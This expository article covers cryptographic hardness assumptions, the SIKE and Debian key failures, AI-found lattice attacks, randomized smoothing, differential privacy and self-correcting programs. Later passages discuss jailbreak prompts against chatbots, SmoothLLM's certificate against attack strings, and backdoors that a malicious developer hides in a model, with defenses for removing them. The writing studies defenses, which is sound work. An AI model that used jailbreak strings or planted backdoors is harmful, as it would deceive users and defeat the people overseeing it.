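The theorem doesn't rule out adaptive reductions, and several of the lattice reductions are adaptive. But the lattice problems they start from aren't believed to be NP-hard. The reductions find only approximately shortest vectors, and for approximations this loose, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. No NP-complete problem has this property unless every problem in NP does, which again seems unlikely. So the security of lattice encryption depends on a more specific assumption than P ≠ NP.

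### SIKE: good coins and a false assumption

SIKE was a public-key scheme meant to resist quantum computers. On 5 July 2022 it advanced to the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. By the end of that month, Castryck and Decru had broken it on one core of an ordinary computer (*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*).

SIKE is based on SIDH, a key exchange from 2011. Each party starts from a public elliptic curve (a cubic curve whose points can be added together), applies a secret map called an isogeny, and publishes the resulting curve. Finding an isogeny between two given curves seems hard. But to combine their secrets, the parties must also publish where their maps send certain auxiliary points.

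According to Castryck and Decru, the best general attack had needed about p^(1/4) steps, where p is the large prime behind the curves. For SIKEp434, the smallest proposed version, that is around 2¹⁰⁸ steps, whereas the new attack took about an hour.

| Version | NIST security level | Time to recover a key |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
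| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

The attack recovers the key a few digits at a time. In SIKEp434, the key has 137 digits in base 3, so there are about 2²¹⁷ possible keys. The attacker guesses the next two digits and uses the auxiliary points to test the guess. The test joins two curves into a surface and follows a chain of maps from it. By a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, the surface at the end splits into two curves again if the guess is right, whereas it almost never splits after a wrong guess. The basic version of the attack needs about 300 tests to recover the whole key.

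Castryck and Decru broke a smaller version, for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize, in six minutes. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reduced this to less than five minutes.

Onuki (2022) pointed out in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* that the plain isogeny problem remained unbroken. The attack solves the version with auxiliary points, which nobody had shown by reduction to be as hard as the plain one. Larger keys wouldn't have helped much, because the attack runs in polynomial time, at least if some plausible conjectures hold. Better random numbers wouldn't have helped either, because the attack works on ordinary random keys.

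### Debian: a sound assumption and bad coins

The reverse happened in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. In 2006 a Debian maintainer removed code from Debian's copy of OpenSSL after a debugging tool flagged it for reading uninitialized memory. That code also fed random data into the generator that produced keys. Without it, the generator's only input that varied between runs was the process ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program, with at most 32,768 possible values.

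Each type and size of key now had at most 32,768 possible values on a given kind of computer. An attacker could generate them all in advance and compare them with a server's public key. This adversary wins the security game every time, even though factoring was no easier than before. If process IDs were spread evenly, two of the first few hundred keys would probably be identical.

The flaw went unnoticed until May 2008. Administrators had to install the corrected software and also find and replace every key that the faulty version had generated. Some keys made elsewhere were at risk too, because the DSA signature scheme uses a fresh secret number for each signature, and anyone who can guess that number can compute the signing key.

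The proofs assume that keys are uniformly random, just as Rabin's bound assumes random bases. Statistical tests might not have caught the problem, since each weak key looked random on its own.

### Post-quantum standards in late 2026

Much of the internet is now moving to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. NIST published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, rely on lattices, while SLH-DSA relies on hash functions. According to the status page *PQC Standardization Process* (NIST, 2017, last updated June 2026), NIST is preparing another lattice signature standard. It has also selected HQC, which uses error-correcting codes. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70 percent of browser traffic to Cloudflare, a large network operator, already uses ML-KEM.

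To keep keys small, ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices instead of fully random ones. In a module lattice, a few random numbers determine many entries of the matrix. Attackers might be able to exploit this added structure. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, as saying that the best known attacks didn't use it.

Lattice assumptions have had some false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) describes how two researchers independently found a fatal error in a claimed quantum attack after eight days. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft claiming another algorithm for a lattice-related problem. Three other researchers then published a theorem that appears to rule out his approach. Simon revised the draft in October, and the dispute was still unsettled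 in the middle of that month.

AI systems have also started to find attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack by its model Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST review. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, which cut the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key for the small HAWK-256 version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The attack still takes exponential time, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to offset it, and its designers withdrew the scheme from the competition.

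The model also sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard secret-key cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it poses no practical threat.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, produced by an internal Claude model, for some problems on module lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, concluded that the algorithm exploits the algebraic structure of these lattices. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and no improved attack by ordinary computers on either kind.

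At the key sizes in use, the algorithm is much slower than older attacks. Martin reported that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels. Lean, the proof-checking program, accepted the proofs, but Anthropic said that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

A quasi-polynomial attack doesn't violate the definition of security, which considers only polynomial-time adversaries, but it would matter a great deal if someone made the attack faster. CIRG expects improvements and leaves open whether they will threaten the standards. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT, told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that there was no cause for panic about systems like banking. Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing at the University of Texas, was more worried and spoke of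 "enormous volatility for cryptography". Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*

CIRG recommends continuing to move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different assumptions. A well-designed combination derives the final key from both schemes, so an attacker has to break both. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

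### Could a chatbot rest on a hardness assumption?

A chatbot's developer could likewise assume that no efficient adversary can find a prompt that makes the model fail, rather than prove that no such prompt exists. Cryptographers already make this kind of assumption about the hash function SHA-256. It turns strings of any length into 256 bits, so infinitely many pairs of strings must share an output, but nobody has published such a pair.

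The first difficulty is stating the problem precisely. Anyone can quickly check a collision in SHA-256 or a solution to an LWE instance, but people disagree about whether a reply is harmful. The developer could make the problem precise by using a fixed classifier to label replies, but the assumption would then cover only the failures that the classifier detects.

Cryptographers can also choose how hard their problems are. For a good cipher, each extra key bit doubles the work of trying every key, while honest users hardly notice the difference. Nobody knows of a similar setting for language models that would make bad prompts exponentially harder to find without adding much computation to ordinary use.

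Encryption and chatbots also differ in their history of attacks. Researchers have studied LWE in public for two decades and factoring for much longer, and the problems have stayed the same. Even a long record without a successful attack can mislead, since researchers broke SIKE after eleven years of public study. Attackers have often succeeded against released chatbots. Searching for bad prompts is also a new problem with each new model, so a failed search on last year's model is only weak evidence about this year's.

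A fast method for solving random LWE instances would also solve a lattice problem that researchers have long believed to be hard. Finding a bad prompt has no known consequence of this kind. A reduction might one day establish one, but it would have to apply to the weights that training produced. Hardness can even help the attacker, who can disguise a harmful request so that a filter with less computing power than the model can't recognize it.

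## Noise added to learned models: smoothed classifiers and private training

Cryptographers can choose a key at random, but a learned model's weights come from training, and nobody fully understands them. Designers can still add random noise, and two methods use it to prove bounds that hold for every input, without a hardness assumption. Randomized smoothing adds noise to a classifier's input and guarantees that small changes to the input can't change the answer. Differential privacy adds noise during training and guarantees that no single training example has much effect on the finished model.

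### A vote over noisy copies

The randomized image classifiers that came out of Yao's game had only measured robustness, and stronger attacks later reduced it. Smoothing comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To label a picture x, the system adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every color value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

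g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr over noise [ f(x + noise) = c ]

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the summed squares of the differences in their color values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If f gives the top class with probability p, above 1/2, then g gives the same answer for every picture closer to x than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A second version of the formula also uses the probability of the runner-up class, and gives a larger radius when the remaining probability is split among several classes.

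A distance of 1 is enough to change a single color value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 color values by 8 of their 255 steps each. The noise moves the picture much farther, typically a distance of about 194 for σ = 0.5 and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel.

The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier. An attack moves the center of the cloud of noisy copies from x to a new picture x′, at a distance r. Among all classifiers that give the top class to a share p of the cloud around x, which one gives it to the smallest share of the cloud around x′? It is the one that makes all its errors on the copies farthest out in the direction of the attack, because those become relatively more common when the cloud moves. Its boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attack, Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations away from x. The attack brings the center r/σ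 standard deviations closer to that plane, so for any f:

Pr over noise [ f(x′ + noise) = top class ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

In the example, the top class's share of votes can fall from 99 percent to 91 percent at a distance of 0.5, to 63 percent at 1, and to 50 percent at 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer beyond it.

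### Certifying one picture

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues used has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p that is correct with 99.9 percent confidence.
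4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

With σ = 0.5, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius is just under 1.15. The number of copies also limits the radius. If all the copies in the second step agree, the procedure can certify a radius of about 1.9 with 100,000 copies, but only 0.75 with 100.

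The certificate is an every-input guarantee:

for all f and x: Pr over noise [ the returned label or radius is false for g ] ≤ 0.001

A smoothed classifier's guarantee allows an attacker to know the weights and choose the picture, as long as the system draws new noise for every query and the attacker doesn't know that noise when choosing how to change the picture (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*). A server that reused one stored list of noise would have the same flaw that GMP's primality test had.

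According to *LipNeXt* (2026), even a 0.1 percent rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and lowering it takes many more samples. It favors networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change, whose certificates involve no chance. The objection to the error rate seems weak, because the rate falls exponentially as the number of samples increases. When all copies agree, three times as many samples reduce the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion, with the same radius. Computing time is a more serious problem. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 of them this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

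A system that only has to answer, without stating a radius, can use fewer copies and abstain when the vote is close. With 100 copies it abstained on 12 percent of ImageNet pictures, and with 10,000 copies on 1 percent. An attacker can exploit the abstentions by choosing a change just inside the radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The system then abstains most of the time, but it almost never gives an answer different from g's.

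### What certified accuracy measures

A certificate means the answer stays the same near a particular picture, whether or not that answer is right. If f labels 99 percent of the noisy copies of a stop sign as a speed limit, the wrong answer gets a radius of 1.16 too. Smoothing also does not repair errors that someone has planted in the network, because the vote may repeat them.

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Each certificate holds for a single picture, but certified accuracy is an average over test pictures, so it depends on the distribution they come from. An attacker who can choose the original picture will choose one that g gets wrong or can't certify.

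These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each distance:

| Source | Test pictures | Distance 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Most of the improvement came from removing the noise before classifying. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. They trained neither model themselves. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as the base classifier.

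The diffusion model estimates some of the noise wrongly, so the cleaned pictures can look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that caused the worst mistakes and trained the classifier on the results. In their tests at a distance of 0.5, this raised the score to 74 percent, from 68 percent for the earlier method with a fine-tuned classifier. The tests used 100 pictures, so the gain is six pictures and could be partly luck.

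Some newer methods give up part of the guarantee to save time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76 percent certified accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, against 29 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison at the same distance (the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values). But the method calculates the effect of the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its figures aren't comparable with certificates that hold for any classifier f.

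Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most certificates with a test that takes little computation, with a threshold set by a form of conformal prediction. At a distance of 0.14 and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the test certified 56 percent of ImageNet pictures using one run of the network per picture, not counting the 50 runs used to choose a label. Ordinary smoothing certified 70 percent but needed 1,950 runs per picture. The new bound covers any small change to a picture, but it holds only on average over the original pictures. The researchers argue that this is often enough because most inputs are not attacks, but it wouldn't be enough against someone who can choose the original picture as well as the change.

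Even the full certificate covers only small changes of one kind. Putting a sticker on a sign or rotating a photograph usually changes the image by far more than the certified radius. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

### Words instead of pixels

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise makes no sense for text, since there is nothing halfway between two words. Researchers have used other kinds of randomness instead. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) cites SAFER, which certifies against word substitutions, and a method that masks random words. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes parts of the text at random.

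The proof for masking is simple. Suppose the system hides each word independently with probability d, and the attacker replaces k words. With probability dᵏ, the mask covers all k replaced words, and the classifier receives the same input it would have received without the attack. The top class's probability therefore falls by at most 1 − dᵏ. If the system hides 90 percent of the words and the top class gets 99 percent of the votes, the answer is safe against any six replacements, because the top class keeps at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.52 of the votes, which is more than half. If the system hides only half the words, this bound is too weak to certify even one replacement. A classifier might recognize the topic of a long review from a tenth of its words, but many questions can't be answered from so little of the text.

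SmoothLLM applies the idea to prompts that try to get a harmful reply out of a language model. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fraction q of the characters in each, runs the model on all of them, and takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the certificate, a lower bound on the probability that the attack fails. The probability is over the random changes, but the bound depends on the assumption that the prompt ends in a "k-unstable" attack string, meaning one that stops working once at least k of its characters change.

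If a 200-character prompt is half attack string, changing 20 characters at random alters about ten in the attack string. If 5 changes there are enough to disable the attack (k = 5), more than 99 percent of the altered copies are harmless and the majority vote is almost certain to be right. If k is 15, only about 2 percent of the copies are guaranteed to be harmless, so the bound is useless. A string of odd symbols found by automated search may well stop working after a few changes, but a harmful request in plain sentences can survive many typing errors.

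*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens the assumption so that the string may still work with a small probability after k changes, and uses data on attacks to set the bound. This is more realistic, but data on known attacks can't bound the success of a new one. Cohen's theorem, by contrast, holds for any change within the radius, however the attacker found it.

### Differential privacy

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, including personal details. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. When the computation is training a model, the input is the whole training dataset, the randomness comes from random choices made during training, and the output is the final weights.

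A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible models:

Pr over r [ M(D) is in S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr over r [ M(D′) is in S ] + δ

In this definition, ε measures privacy loss and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) gives the stricter form, in which δ is zero.

Suppose ε is 2, so e^ε is about 7.4, and δ is small enough to ignore. An attacker examines the model to find out whether Alice's record was in the data. If the attacker's test comes back positive 1 percent of the time when her record is absent, it can come back positive at most 7.4 percent of the time when the record is present. An attacker who started with even odds can become at most 88 percent sure that her record was in the data.

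The bound covers every attack because it covers every set S of models. An attacker might send millions of prompts, study the weights directly, or combine them with stolen files. Whatever the method, the models that lead the attacker to conclude that Alice's record was in the training data form one such set. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes this property as immunity to post-processing. The bound holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, unlike the security of a practical cipher.

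The randomness of training does not protect a released model against bad prompts, because the weights are already fixed when the prompts are written. It does help with privacy by limiting what someone can learn about the training data from the weights, because the data were fixed before the training program drew its noise. Searching the weights later is post-processing, so it does not weaken this protection.

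### Clip, add noise, account

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the version of training that most private models use. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to reduce the error on some examples, and takes a small step that way. The private version does the following at each step:

1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each.
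2. Clip the gradients: shrink any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normal noise with a standard deviation proportional to C.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

After clipping, one example can shift the sum by at most C, however unusual it is and whatever the network has learned so far. The noise then hides a shift of that size, just as it hides a small change to a picture.

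Google trained its model VaultGemma with noise of 0.61 × C. If a particular piece of text were certain to be in the batch, an attacker who saw the noisy sum and accepted 1 percent false alarms could detect the text up to 24 percent of the time. That would be a poor guarantee after one step, and the training took 100,000 steps. But a given piece of text had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch, and the attacker doesn't know which batches contained it, so each step reveals far less about whether the text was used.

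The noise in the sum doesn't grow with the batch, so larger batches leave less noise in the average. For this reason, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) recommends spending a given amount of computing on a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 pieces of text.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it described as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of a long document or several short ones packed together.

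The privacy came at a considerable cost in quality:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna report that VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. Private training may not explain all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design. VaultGemma also makes things up more often than Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy scores for VaultGemma of 43 percent on AI topics and 40 percent on science, compared with 52 and 50 percent for Gemma 3.

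In return, no single sequence has much influence. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw it. But a fact that appears in many sequences is unprotected, so the model can learn and repeat, for example, a person's home address that appears in dozens of documents.

The guarantee is much weaker for repeated text. Some documents could enter VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Applying the definition once per copy multiplies the allowed factors together, so for a sequence with seven copies the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

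Two tests of memorization gave different results for this reason. Google took about a million random samples from the training data and gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly in one try and 9.8 percent in five. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on a similar recipe without privacy, completed 10.9 percent in one try. Diwan, Wang and Alabi couldn't confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and their result is consistent with the privacy guarantee.

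Sinha and McKenna point out that where it's clear who wrote what, treating all of one user's text as the protected record would be a stronger choice. Even then, differential privacy would protect only the training data. It doesn't cover what users type into the model later, and it doesn't make the model's answers true or harmless.

### When the code adds the wrong noise

A small programming error can void the whole guarantee, and the model will still seem to work normally. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) writes out one such error, with B as the batch size:

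correct: (1/B) × sum of clip(gradient) + noise

faulty: sum of clip(gradient / B) + noise

The two lines look almost the same. With a batch of 1,000 and C = 1, the correct version limits each example's effect on the average to 0.001, and the programmer sets the noise to match. The faulty version divides each gradient by 1,000 before clipping, so clipping rarely shrinks anything and one example can shift the result by up to 1, which makes the noise a thousand times too small for the worst case.

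Auditors look for such errors by running the training program with and without a chosen record and counting how often an attack can tell which models were trained on it. If the claimed ε is 2, an attack with a 1 percent false alarm rate can detect the record at most 7.4 percent of the time, so a detection rate of 20 percent means the claim is false. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) reports an audit of an open-source program that had outperformed the previous best by a factor of 30. The audit showed with 99.9999999 percent confidence that the program didn't meet its stated guarantee.

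*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes an error much like Debian's. An official example for JAX, Google's machine-learning library, reused a random seed, so different parts of the model received the same noise. The paper's audit of one faulty program with a claimed ε of 1.27 showed that the true value was above 35. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that researchers have found bugs in many implementations, and that some of these bugs removed the protection completely.

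An audit can show that a privacy guarantee is false, but passing an audit doesn't prove that the guarantee holds. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) deliberately introduced three errors that raised ε from a claimed 8 to between 12 and 22. One earlier auditing method missed all three, another caught two, and the paper's own method caught all of them. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes running audits automatically whenever developers change the code.

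### One argument behind both guarantees

Smoothing grew out of differential privacy. In 2019 Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues treated a picture as a dataset and made the classifier's random output private with respect to small changes in the picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the same derivation. If δ is zero, a small change can lower the top class's probability by at most a factor of e^ε and raise any other class's by at most the same factor. The top class therefore stays on top if it is initially more than e^(2ε) times as likely as the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues dropped the privacy definition and directly compared the noise distributions around the original and changed pictures, which guaranteed the top class within a larger radius of the original.

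In both methods, the designers choose a noise distribution and calculate how much it overlaps with a slightly shifted copy of itself. In smoothing, the shift is the attacker's change to the picture, and in private training it is one example's clipped gradient. The network processes only the noisy result, and processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart than their overlap allows. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) accordingly defines a smoothing guarantee as one that holds for every base function.

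The argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it can prove only that two results are close, either the answers for two similar pictures or the models trained on two similar datasets. Proving that an answer is correct or harmless also requires knowing that a nearby answer is correct or harmless.

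## Self-correcting programs: from most inputs to every input

For some mathematical functions, random choices can also turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is almost certainly right on any given input, even an input on which the original always fails. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced these self-correcting programs in 1990. Their method runs the faulty program on random inputs, with no step for finding its errors.

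### A linear function modulo a prime

Let f(x) = c × x mod p, for a prime p and a fixed number c, and let P be a program that should compute f but is wrong on some inputs. To find f(x), the corrector does the following:

1. Draw u uniformly at random from 0 to p − 1.
2. Run P on x + u (mod p) and on u.
3. Return P(x + u) − P(u) mod p.

Because f(x + u) = f(x) + f(u), the result is right whenever both calls are.

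Take p = 101 and c = 37, so that f(10) = 370 mod 101 = 67. Suppose P is wrong on five inputs, one of which is 10. If the corrector draws u = 58, it runs P on 68 and 58. If P is right on both, it returns 92 and 25, and the corrector gets the correct answer, 92 − 25 = 67, without running P on 10.

Only five values of u make the call on u fail. Only five make the call on x + u fail, since each wrong input b corresponds to the single value u = b − x. So at most 10 of the 101 possible values of u can spoil the result, wherever the five errors are and whichever x the user asks about. In general, if P is wrong on a share ε of its inputs:

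for all x: Pr over u [ P(x + u) − P(u) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ 2ε

A program that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs therefore gives a corrector that errs with probability at most 10 percent at every x. A majority vote over 21 runs, each with a new u, errs with probability at most about 1.4 in a million.

Self-correction turns a guarantee for uniformly random inputs into a guarantee for every input. An attacker can choose the errors in P and the input x, but must fix them before the corrector draws u.

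P must also be a fixed program. Each call on its own is uniformly random and reveals nothing about x, but subtracting one from the other gives x. If P's answers could depend on both calls, an attacker could make it fail on a chosen x.

### Which functions can be corrected

A random self-reduction computes a function at any chosen input from its values at random inputs. Each random input must be uniformly distributed on its own, but the inputs may depend on one another. According to *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024), Blum and colleagues showed that every function with such a reduction has a self-corrector. If the program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs and the reduction calls it k times, one run errs with probability at most kε. A majority vote over repeated runs is therefore sure to help only if ε is below 1/(2k).

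Multiplication takes four calls to P. The corrector splits each number at random into two parts, x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, and adds the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that if P is wrong on at most one pair in sixteen, all four products are right at least three-quarters of the time. The same approach works for modular exponentiation and for multiplying matrices or polynomials over a finite field.

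Richard Lipton found a reduction for polynomials. To evaluate a polynomial f of degree d at x, draw a random direction r and evaluate f at d + 1 points along the line x + r, x + 2r, and so on. Along this line f is a polynomial in one variable, so d + 1 values determine it, including its value at x. For degree 2 the formula is:

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r)

One such polynomial is the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For an n × n matrix it has degree n, so the reduction needs n + 1 calls. If the algorithm is right on all but a fraction 1/(3(n + 1)) of matrices, as assumed in lecture notes from the University of Washington, each run of the corrector succeeds with probability at least 2/3. For 10 × 10 matrices, that fraction is about 3 percent.

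These reductions also show that some problems are hard on average. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* notes that if a self-correctable function has no efficient algorithm for its worst inputs, it has none that works on nearly all inputs either. The lattice reductions behind modern encryption use the same kind of reasoning.

### Checking that a program is right on most inputs

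If the correct answers are unavailable, a self-test can compare a program P's answers with one another. For a linear function, the test draws random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). According to MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, if the check fails on a fraction δ < 1/16 of pairs, P agrees with some linear function on all but at most a fraction 2δ of inputs.

That function may be the wrong one, since a program that always returns 0 passes every time. Warmbrand describes a second test for this. For remainders after division by R, for example, the test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the answer (modulo R).

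A moderate pass rate doesn't show that a program is close to a linear function. Don Coppersmith's counterexample returns 0, 1 or −1, depending on whether x leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. It passes on seven-ninths of all pairs, but the nearest linear function agrees with it on only a third of inputs.

### When the errors have to be scattered

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) illustrate self-correction with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on 15 percent of inputs. They assume that P's errors fall on inputs chosen independently at random. To add x and y, the corrector uses P to compute x + u and y − u for a random u, then uses P again to add the two results.

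The example needs this assumption because its calls are not uniformly distributed. There are n² possible additions, one for each pair of numbers. If the user asks for 3 + 4 and the intermediate results are correct, the final call adds two numbers whose sum is 7 (modulo n), and only n pairs have that sum. With n = 1,000, an attacker can make that final call wrong every time by corrupting just those pairs, which are 0.1 percent of all additions. If the errors are scattered at random and n is large, about 15 percent of the pairs with any given sum are wrong. All three calls are then right about 61 percent of the time, which is enough for a majority vote.

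If the corrector split both numbers at random, every call to P would have uniformly random inputs, but the corrector would then have to add the two partial sums itself, and if it could add reliably, it wouldn't need P.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that a malicious developer builds into a model. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax office that buys a model to flag fraudulent filings. The model is right on 90 percent of filings, but the developer tells anyone who pays how to get a fraudulent filing approved with a small change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Goldwasser and three others had proved in 2022 that a developer can hide some backdoors so well that finding them would require breaking standard encryption.

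The method in the 2024 paper removes backdoors without looking for them. It requires the cleaned model to be nearly the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the developer supplied, so the developer has almost no influence over the result, including which inputs the cleaned model still gets wrong.

A global mitigator produces a whole new model. It works when the inputs are uniformly random strings of n values, each 1 or −1, and the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the n values. In a Fourier-heavy function, every weight is either zero or has an absolute value of at least some threshold τ.

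The mitigator queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights. If the model and the true labels are both close enough to the Fourier-heavy function, each of the model's weights is within τ/3 of the function's corresponding weight. A weight that is zero in the function is then at most τ/3 in the model, and one that is at least τ in the function is at least 2τ/3 in the model, so a cutoff of τ/2 gives the same list of parities whatever the developer did. The mitigator then estimates the weights from new labeled examples, without using the suspect model.

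Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees, which reach an answer after a few yes-or-no questions. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that learning such functions from random examples alone takes longer. But the theorem applies only if the suspect model is very accurate. For a tree of depth 7 on 128 input bits, the model can be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000.

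### Cleaning one answer at a time

A local mitigator takes a single input x* and returns only the cleaned answer for it. Goldwasser and colleagues built one for labels that are close to a linear function of n real numbers, with inputs uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region, such as a ball.

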